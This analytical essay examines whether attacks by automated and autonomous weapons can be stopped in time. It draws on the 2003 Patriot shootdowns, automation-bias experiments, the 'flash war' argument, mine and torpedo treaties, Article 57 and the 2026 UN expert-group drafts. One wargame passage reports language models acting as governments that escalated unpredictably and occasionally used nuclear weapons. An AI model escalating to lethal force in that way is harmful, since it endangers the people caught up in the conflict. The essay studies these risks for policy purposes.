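Suppose a crew correctly identifies an enemy soldier in a trench and launches a drone that will take four minutes to reach the soldier. After three minutes, the soldier throws down the rifle and raises both hands. IHL protects a person who has clearly surrendered, so the attack should stop.

A crew that is watching can easily abort, because a minute is left and responding takes 16 seconds. If the link has failed and the drone is set to continue, the soldier dies, even though the crew chose a lawful target and the drone did what its designers intended. If the crew had instead fired a shell with a flight time of thirty seconds, the soldier would have died before surrendering.

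This case raises a problem for the claim that an unstoppable attack is acceptable if a human chose the target. A human chose this target, but the soldier's surrender made the decision out of date. An autonomous weapon would do worse, because it may select the soldier after the surrender. No human would ever have made a correct decision to attack that soldier, and the weapon would have to recognise raised hands by itself, as the retired South Korean sentry robot could.

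Soldiers have never been able to surrender to artillery, and some armies may cite this to defend attacks that cannot be halted. But artillery crews have no way to call back a shell, whereas a drone's designers can decide whether its crew will be able to call it back.

### An abort button that nobody is watching

An attack may go unhalted even when a drone has a reliable link, a tested abort command and plenty of time before each strike. If the operator is away, or is supervising thirty other drones on the same screen, the drone could attack an ambulance without anyone intervening.

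The attack was not strictly irreversible, because somebody could have stopped it. It would also fall outside China's wording, which requires "no way to terminate the operation". Yet in the timing condition, noticing takes longer than the time left, so the people in the ambulance are no better off than if the drone had no radio.

Scharre's thermostat example suggests how to classify such a weapon. He writes that a thermostat its owner can adjust by phone is supervised while the owner is observing it. By the same reasoning, a drone with an abort button is unsupervised while nobody is monitoring it, even if its manual describes it as supervised. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a less visible version, in which a supervisor is present but short decision times and automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output) reduce supervision to rubber-stamping.

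A drone that nobody is watching and a drone that nobody can stop need different remedies. A drone without an abort command needs new equipment, while an unwatched drone needs an operator with few enough drones to follow, which an army can arrange without changing the weapon. But *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that teaming humans with machines would not alone be enough to prevent unintended harm. Even an operator who watches constantly has to recognise an ambulance while the attack can still be called off.

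## Whether human supervisors stop automated weapons in time

In the spring of 2003, American Patriot crews in Kuwait and Iraq shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, already had human supervisors and an abort command.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot missile system, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

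Engineers took the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where its software is much more likely to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but grew confident in it after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

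### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew on the ground saw a symbol on their radar display indicating an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

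The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

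The crew could have held their fire, and the board thought the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Neither account mentions an attempt to abort the crew's own missile after launch, and they had no reason to try while they believed they were under attack.

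### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

On 2 April a radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected position of the ballistic missile, found an American F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

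Central Command gave a different account in its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, two batteries and their command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

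Hawley's version explains that mistake, and he later worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns, but he published his account fourteen years after the event. The two versions differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, the people in charge believed there was a missile when there was none. If interference produced the tracks at both batteries, the second report did not independently confirm the first.

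Aborting the interceptor was technically possible. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, because it judged that there was enough evidence after launch to abort. Hawley considered this hindsight because he doubted that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the investigators recommended

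The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The Board traced the shootdowns to three shortfalls. The identification equipment worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information. The Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

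Iraq launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. That makes about 4,600 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. The accident rate therefore looks very different depending on what one divides by:

- 2 shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005 per cent.
- 2 shootdowns in 11 engagements is 18 per cent.

The first figure would matter to a pilot, but the second matters more to a supervisor because it gives the share of real engagements that were mistakes. If friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, software that is almost always right about friendly aircraft can still be wrong in nearly one engagement in five. An operator who trusts the system because it rarely raises a false alarm will trust it too much when it recommends firing.

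The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. An Army briefing had already advised running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) identified automation bias among the operators but put most of the blame on earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders. Crews had practised routine drills and seldom faced confusing cases. The Army's own board called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

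Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training helps only partly. The Army added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He had come to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

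The Patriot cases are relevant to newer weapons because better recognition software will make fewer mistakes, and long periods without mistakes make operators complacent. But newer weapons may differ in what the supervisor can see. A Patriot crew sees a symbol on a screen, and the symbol for a missile looks the same whether or not there is a missile. The supervisor of a loitering munition may have a video feed, which can show a bus that the software has missed.

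### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen at the Lohatlha training ground. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun was at the right-hand end of a line of eight, spaced 20 metres apart, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). In his account, the gun jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. It then swung left and fired along the line. Early speculation had instead blamed the gun's computer, and the accident is still sometimes described as one caused by a robot.

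The guns were in manual mode, with their barrels clamped in position. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that a board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure abroad. The police also cleared the software. Richard Young, a defence technology executive quoted in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), blamed negligence instead. He believed that the crew had been firing without end-stops, which are physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to.

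Whether anyone could have stopped the gun depends on how long it fired, and published accounts differ widely on this. Guns of this type normally fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, or about nine a second.

| Account | Shells fired | Duration | Shells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press report, 13 October 2007 | Hundreds, until a 500-round magazine was empty | Not given; about 27 seconds at the normal rate of both barrels | about 18 |
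| Minister, 16 October 2007 | 15 to 20, from one barrel | One-eighth of a second | 120 to 160 |
| Engelbrecht, January 2008 | 8 | 2 seconds | 4 |

The minister's figures cannot both be right, because one barrel would fire 15 to 20 shells in about two seconds, which is also the duration Engelbrecht gives. The Mail & Guardian report *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes an officer risking her life in a failed attempt to stop the gun. Such an attempt is conceivable in 27 seconds but hardly in two. The report appeared the day after the accident, before any inquiry, and its count of five guns also conflicts with the minister's eight.

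Stopping the gun at Lohatlha was therefore probably impossible, and the only evidence that anyone tried is weak. The incident has little bearing on autonomous weapons, since no software chose those soldiers as targets. It does support the modest point that a built-in limit, such as a steel end-stop, can work when two seconds is too little time for a supervisor to act. A limit on a drone's flight time works on the same principle.

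### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigators already know the outcome when they judge what an operator should have noticed. Experimenters can avoid that problem by giving comparable people the same task with and without a machine's help.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that usually announced when something needed attention. Six times, the aid stayed silent when the gauges showed that a response was needed. Students without the aid responded correctly 97 per cent of the time, and students with it 59 per cent. When the aid instead recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they had been told that the gauges were always reliable.

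The study closest to the Patriot problem is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice, which they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

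People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course could leave a supervisor more inclined to defer to the machine than no course would. That would fit the Patriot crews, whose training covered the routines and taught them to trust the system.

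*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot gave advice that was in fact random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their judgement about two times in three. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

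None of these participants was a trained operator at work, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The Holbrook task also made people unusually dependent on advice, because the images had disappeared by the time they had to choose. The effects may differ in size among military crews, but their direction is probably the same, since Hawley found the same habit among soldiers who had every reason to take the task seriously.

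Supervisors may also struggle to oversee many weapons at once. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles*, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation. Operators also did markedly worse once they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The missiles largely flew themselves and needed only an occasional decision, so an operator who has to check what each drone is about to hit could presumably supervise fewer.

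### Two automated forces facing each other

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre worries that an enemy's machines will respond to a mistaken strike before any supervisor can step in. He calls the result a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" on the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

That afternoon an automated program began selling futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell at a later date) worth about $4.1 billion. Its rate of selling depended on the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover.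 The crash came from the interaction of programs that were each following their own rules, and no single firm could have tested that interaction beforehand.

Scharre's other example is the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth began running an old, disused function and sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its supervisors had time to act and full access to the machines. Staff noticed within minutes that something was wrong but did not know what. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

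Scharre's argument by analogy runs as follows.

1. Rival forces, like rival trading firms, keep their software secret, so neither can test how the two will interact.
2. Both gain from reacting faster, so both are tempted to take people out of the reaction.
3. An interaction that nobody foresaw can then do great damage before people understand it.
4. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can halt both sides in a war.

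Stock exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the 2010 flash crash, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike. Rival governments can agree on hotlines or rules of conduct before a crisis, but each still relies on its rival to stop the rival's weapons.

The third step also assumes that each side responds to an attack with more force than it received. Suppose each response is 20 per cent larger than the last and follows ten seconds later. After five minutes, the 30th response is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, times as large as the original strike. If each response is instead 10 per cent smaller, the 30th is only 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, times as large. Speed therefore worsens a conflict that is already escalating but does not by itself cause escalation. A military can set in advance how strongly its weapons may respond, even if it cannot supervise each response.

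Weapons are also slower than share orders. A Harpy needs more than half an hour to cover 100 kilometres, and it can attack only once. The analogy is closest when forces are already near each other, such as ships in a strait, or when the weapons are cyber tools that need no time to travel.

### Wargames

Nobody has watched two largely automated forces in a crisis, so researchers have used wargames. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had people play governments in a future East Asian crisis where AI and autonomous weapons were widely used. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. For example, a ship may slow or turn away to send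 such a signal, but software that only classifies threats would miss it.

Newer games have put language models in charge of governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulations with eight countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. They also chose national policy turn by turn and had no weapons that fired within seconds, so the games did not test Scharre's argument.

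A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is. RAND's players knew that nobody would die, and the game's designers decided how the weapons behaved. If the rules of a game let machines respond to force with force before players can intervene, some unintended escalation is almost inevitable. The RAND result is still a good reason to examine the rules by which real weapons would respond.

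### The case for automatic defences

Guns like the Phalanx have defended ships since around 1980, and there are few known cases of them killing the wrong people. This is partly because crews rarely leave them in automatic mode, and mostly do so at sea with little else nearby, so their record is weaker evidence about a weapon that searches a crowded area for hours. Removing the automatic mode would also have a drawback. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire without its permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and that "luckily" there were none left to shoot at. He still favours a high level of automation against a large missile attack.

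Human crews also make fatal mistakes when automation plays little part. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. They misread the ship's Aegis system and reported that the plane was descending towards them, when the system had correctly recorded it climbing. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had believed equipment that was wrong. The captain of the *Vincennes* authorised the shot, so requiring a human decision would not have saved the airliner.

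In a more recent case, people failed to halt an attack even after being told to. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, about a minute apart. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had finished their flights by then, because the delay in deciding alone was several times longer than the attack.

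Faulty equipment contributed to USS *Gettysburg* shooting down a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The ship's identification system and data link had been failing for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know the identification system was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators still judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong, given the information available. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a mistake. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting.

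Such accidents have continued. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. The investigation into the F-16 is still under way. These losses are not evidence for or against automatic weapons until investigators establish what part software played in choosing the targets.

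The *Vincennes* shootdown killed more people than both Patriot shootdowns together, but mostly because more people were on board the aircraft. A fair comparison would need the number of times that crews and machines faced an ambiguous target and the share they got wrong, and no navy publishes that. The accident record also leaves out most of the supervisors' successes, because when an operator notices a mistake and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. *Gettysburg* had targeted a third jet that night and did not fire on it, which became public only because of what happened to the other two.

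## Rules that require a way to end an attack

Supervisors often notice a mistake too late to stop an attack. Some of the oldest rules on weapons require the weapon to make itself harmless after a set time or event, without relying on a supervisor.

### Mines that drift and torpedoes that miss

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, both navies laid mines that broke loose and drifted through the waters off northern China. China had stayed neutral, and its delegate told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which covers torpedoes and contact mines (mines that explode when a ship touches them).

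The convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. The convention does not require anyone to be able to recall these weapons, and it allows drifting mines up to an hour of irreversible operation.

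Torpedoes are the closest of these weapons to a modern drone because they move under their own power and can steer themselves. The Harpy would satisfy a similar rule for drones, since it destroys itself if it finds no radar during its mission. But unlike a torpedo, a Harpy has no particular target at launch, so it can fly for hours without having missed anything. Some modern torpedoes also turn round and attack again if their first pass fails, and the convention does not specify whether such a torpedo has missed at that point or only when its battery runs out.

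The convention is weak even for mines. It applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party to it, and it lets countries with older mines convert them "as soon as possible". Its literal wording does not cover mines that sense a ship's sound or magnetism, such as the CAPTOR.

### A thousand scattered mines

The CCW's Amended Protocol II, from 1996, also contains a rule of this kind, for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that at most one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

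| Time since an army scattered 1,000 mines | Most that may still work |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 |
| After 30 days | 100 |
| After 120 days | 1 |

Both mechanisms can fail in at most 0.1 per cent of all the mines. If 10 per cent of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the backup therefore has to disable at least 99 of every 100 of those. This is harder if the two mechanisms tend to fail together. Cold weather, for example, might stop a mine's self-destruct circuit from firing and also make its battery last longer.

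Most of the danger that the protocol allows comes in the first month. If all 1,000 mines stay active until day 30, they create 30,000 mine-days of danger, counting each active mine once per day. The 100 leftover mines can add at most 9,000 more by day 120. The failure limits reduce the danger after the mines have served their purpose, but they do not make active mines any better at distinguishing soldiers from farmers.

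A mobile weapon is a harder case, mainly because it can travel farther. A mine drifting at 3.7 kilometres per hour (about two knots) could end up anywhere within about 43 square kilometres in the hour that the Hague convention allows. In the same hour, a Harpy flying at its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour could reach any point within about 107,500 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Iceland and 2,500 times as large as the mine's. An army can map a minefield, fence it and warn people to keep out, but it cannot fence an area that large.

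A drone also does its damage much sooner than a mine. A 30-day limit would have no effect on a weapon that flies for three hours, so a useful limit would have to be in minutes. Drones are easier to regulate than mines in one respect, because they run out of fuel, but that advantage disappears if a drone can land and wait for a target.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The protocol dates from 1977 and does not mention autonomous weapons.

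On a strict reading, armed forces must always be able to abort an attack. The wording gives this reading some support, because "shall be cancelled" is unqualified, while neighbouring provisions require only what is "feasible". The duty would also mean little if armed forces could avoid it by buying weapons that cannot receive an order to abort.

But this reading would make every artillery shell illegal, and no government accepts that. States have kept using shells, bombs and unguided rockets since 1977, and no one has seriously argued that each of them breaches Article 57. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty, also states the duty less strictly, as one to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The CCW's protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in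 the circumstances, including military ones.

The more lenient reading requires people to abort an attack if they can, and otherwise allows them to rely on limits they set before launch. The table shows how both readings apply to four attacks.

| Attack | If armed forces must always be able to abort | If they must abort only where feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Shell with a flight time of 30 seconds | Unlawful | Lawful, if the gunners checked the target |
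| Harpy over open sea, with no civilian radars expected | Unlawful | Probably lawful |
| Harpy near a civilian airport whose radar it might mistake for a military one | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, because the crew chose a weapon that nobody could correct |
| Drone with a working abort command that nobody is watching | Meets the requirement | Doubtful, because somebody could have watched |

The strict reading gives poor results at both ends of the table. It prohibits the shell, even though its gunners could learn nothing useful in 30 seconds, and a weapon can satisfy it with an abort button even if nobody will press it. The lenient reading fits practice better, but an army that leaves out the radio has made an abort infeasible and could then claim that the duty no longer applies.

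Another part of Article 57 largely closes this loophole. Attackers have to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so an army that could have used a drone with an abort command has to justify using one without it. Heavy jamming might be a good justification, because the radio would not have worked anyway. Saving a little money on each drone would be a bad justification for a three-hour flight that crosses a town. The longer the flight and the more civilians nearby, the stronger the reason would have to be.

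The phrase "becomes apparent" is also difficult to apply because a fact has to become apparent to somebody. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that IHL places obligations on states and people, "not on machines". If a drone's camera records a school bus and no person sees the picture, then arguably nothing has become apparent and the duty to cancel the attack never arises. This reading would give armies a reason not to monitor the camera feeds. The separate duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians counts against this reading, but it does not specify how much monitoring is required.

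The United States and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so for them the argument is about customary law. Türkiye said in September 2026 that accepting the GGE's elements did not mean it regarded them as settled customary rules, according to a United Nations transcript.

### The American rule on unfinished engagements

Directive 3000.09 requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to stop an attack or request operator input if they cannot finish it within the intended time and area. The 2012 edition mentioned only time, and the Pentagon added the area in 2023.

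Limits on an attack's duration and area are more practical than Article 57(2)(b) in one way, because engineers can build a weapon that stays within them even if it cannot recognize civilians. The weapon needs a clock, a way to determine its position and a program that ends the attack when it reaches either limit.

For the same reason, the rule cannot replace a duty to cancel. Suppose a drone has an hour to search a square ten kilometres on each side. After twenty minutes it finds a school bus there, mistakes it for a troop carrier and dives. The drone is within its time and area limits, so the rule on unfinished engagements does not stop it. Only a person who sees the error, or better recognition software, could prevent the strike.

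The directive also sets no maximum time or area. A commander could set ten hours and a whole province as the limits of a search, though other parts of the directive and IHL may still rule out the attack. The rule is Pentagon policy, so it binds only the US military and the Pentagon can change it.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call more broadly for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with these principles. The United States therefore already asks its engineers for something close to what the GGE's drafts proposed for every country.

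### Deactivation in the Geneva drafts

The December 2025 draft listed measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control over LAWS. One was that the weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

The words "and/or" allow a state to choose between timely deactivation and self-destruction, which solve different problems. Timely deactivation can save a bus that stops beside the target. Self-destruction at the end of a flight protects people from a weapon that has found nothing to attack, much as the Hague rule does for torpedoes, but it comes too late to save the bus. The original Harpy would satisfy the clause although nobody can call it back. The draft also did not define "timely", and no single time limit would suit both a gun that fires every few seconds and a submarine that patrols for weeks.

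By July 2026 the measures were in paragraph 36 of the Chair's draft report. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep subparagraphs (a) to (d) and not to lose their level of detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, listed what the paragraph contained:

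- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on scale, target types, time, space and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The deactivation clause was therefore still in the draft three days before the Group adopted its report. The Chair then moved the discussion of human control into evening sessions that had no public record. On 3 September he presented a revised draft and explained its main changes, according to a United Nations transcript. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful LAWS because some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He did not mention removing the deactivation clause. He had also split one of the measures on human control in two, which would have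 moved the deactivation clause from (d) to (e).

Governments changed the text again on the last day. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and a human to review AI-identified targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also summarised the Post's report, leading with the loss of human review.

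Deactivation is not among the deletions in these accounts, but the Post may have listed only examples. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria did not name the delegations or the paragraphs.

In its statement on the evening of 4 September, Türkiye treated paragraph 36(d) as a provision about mission parameters, and said it understood that a weapon may still navigate and protect itself within parameters that a human has authorised. This is equally consistent with the Chair's renumbering, which put deactivation at (e), and with deactivation having been removed from the text. The meeting also continued for some hours after Türkiye spoke, so the text could have changed afterwards.

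The deactivation clause therefore probably survived until 3 September, but this evidence does not establish whether it is in the adopted text or which government, if any, wanted it changed. Readers can check for the clause in paragraph 36 of the report, which EJIL: Talk! identifies as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Even if the clause is there, it creates no legal duty, because the report contains only elements of a possible instrument.

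### Limits in place of recall

The December draft limits flight time and the number of strikes, which still works when the radio is jammed, and it also limits the area and the types of target. But people set all four limits before launch, whereas they can base an abort command on what they learn afterwards.

A time limit reduces the chance that the situation changes during the flight. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any hour that civilians arrive beside a target. The chance that they arrive within *t* hours is 1 − 0.95^*t*. For a HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes, that is 0.4 per cent. For a Harpy that searches for 2.7 hours, it is about 13 per cent, and a limit of half an hour would reduce it to 2.5 per cent. The limit would also cut the Harpy's search time by more than four-fifths, so an army would need more drones to find the same radars.

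An area limit works best if somebody has examined the area first. If every 500 square kilometres contains one civilian object that the software would mistake for a target, a drone that can search 2,500 square kilometres may come across five. An area of 100 square kilometres would contain 0.2 on average, and a planner could check that much ground in recent satellite pictures. However, the limit depends on accurate navigation, and jamming satellite signals could shift the boundary the drone follows by several kilometres. Civilians can also drive across a boundary they cannot see.

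Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage a fault can do. A gun that would otherwise fire at twenty wrong targets can hit only two if its limit is two. A limit on each drone achieves nothing for drones that explode on impact, because each can attack only once. If forty of them share a fault, only a limit on the whole operation would help. The December draft referred to the "scale of the operation", which could cover such a limit.

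Limits on target types depend on what kinds of object civilians use. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status this way. The December draft had a looser restriction to "military objects", and the ICRC objected that the July draft had none.

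| Measure | What it helps against | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Duration limit | Changes late in a long flight | A bus that arrives in the first few minutes |
| Area limit | A weapon that strays into a town | Civilians who enter the area |
| Limit on target types | Objects that go back to civilian use | Software that takes a lorry for a tank |
| Limit on engagements | A long series of mistaken strikes | The strikes within the limit |
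| Abort command | Any mistake that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody sees, or that happen after a lost link |

Of the four limits, target types are the least reliable safeguard against faulty recognition software, because the weapon uses that same software to apply them. A clock or a counter works independently of the software, so it can stop an attack even when the software is wrong. Steel end-stops might have held the gun at Lohatlha in the same way. An army that gives up the ability to recall a weapon should therefore not rely on target types alone.

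Paragraph 36 required people to judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan argued on 2 September that people can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that the judgment is meaningful only if the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. If the Post's report is right, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement for predictability and reliability two days later. People can still enforce a limit of thirty minutes and 100 square kilometres on an unpredictable weapon, but they know much less about what it will do within those limits.

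### Positions on new rules

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want a binding treaty, while Russia, Türkiye and probably the United States do not.

| | Control over attacks | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Keep the July measures, restrict targets to military objectives by nature and ban attacks on people | Yes, with negotiations in 2027 |
| Human Rights Watch | Keep the July measures, including deactivation, and ban weapons that target people | Yes |
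| United States | Apply existing IHL, without a new prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot limit | Expected to oppose |
| Russia | Human control, in a form that each state chooses | No |
| Türkiye | No constant, direct human control | No |

Both organisations treated the July draft as a minimum. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking IHL, partly because some of those people may be wounded or surrendering. Human Rights Watch was willing to leave the ban it seeks on such weapons to later negotiations. After the weakened text was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called it a sufficient foundation for starting negotiations.

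On 2 September, the US delegation objected on legal grounds, arguing that several paragraphs of the draft misstated IHL or went beyond the CCW's scope. It said paragraph 32, which prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, was unclear and repeated another paragraph. The delegation could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but did not want a new prohibition where existing ones applied.

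The ICRC partly agrees with this, since it describes paragraph 32 in its paper as reflecting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The two sides disagree about whether the law is worth restating for these weapons. Restating it is probably worthwhile, because engineers and procurement officers can act on "anticipated and limited" more easily than on a general ban on indiscriminate attacks. But the American worry is also reasonable, because new wording for an old rule can lead to arguments about whether the rule has changed.

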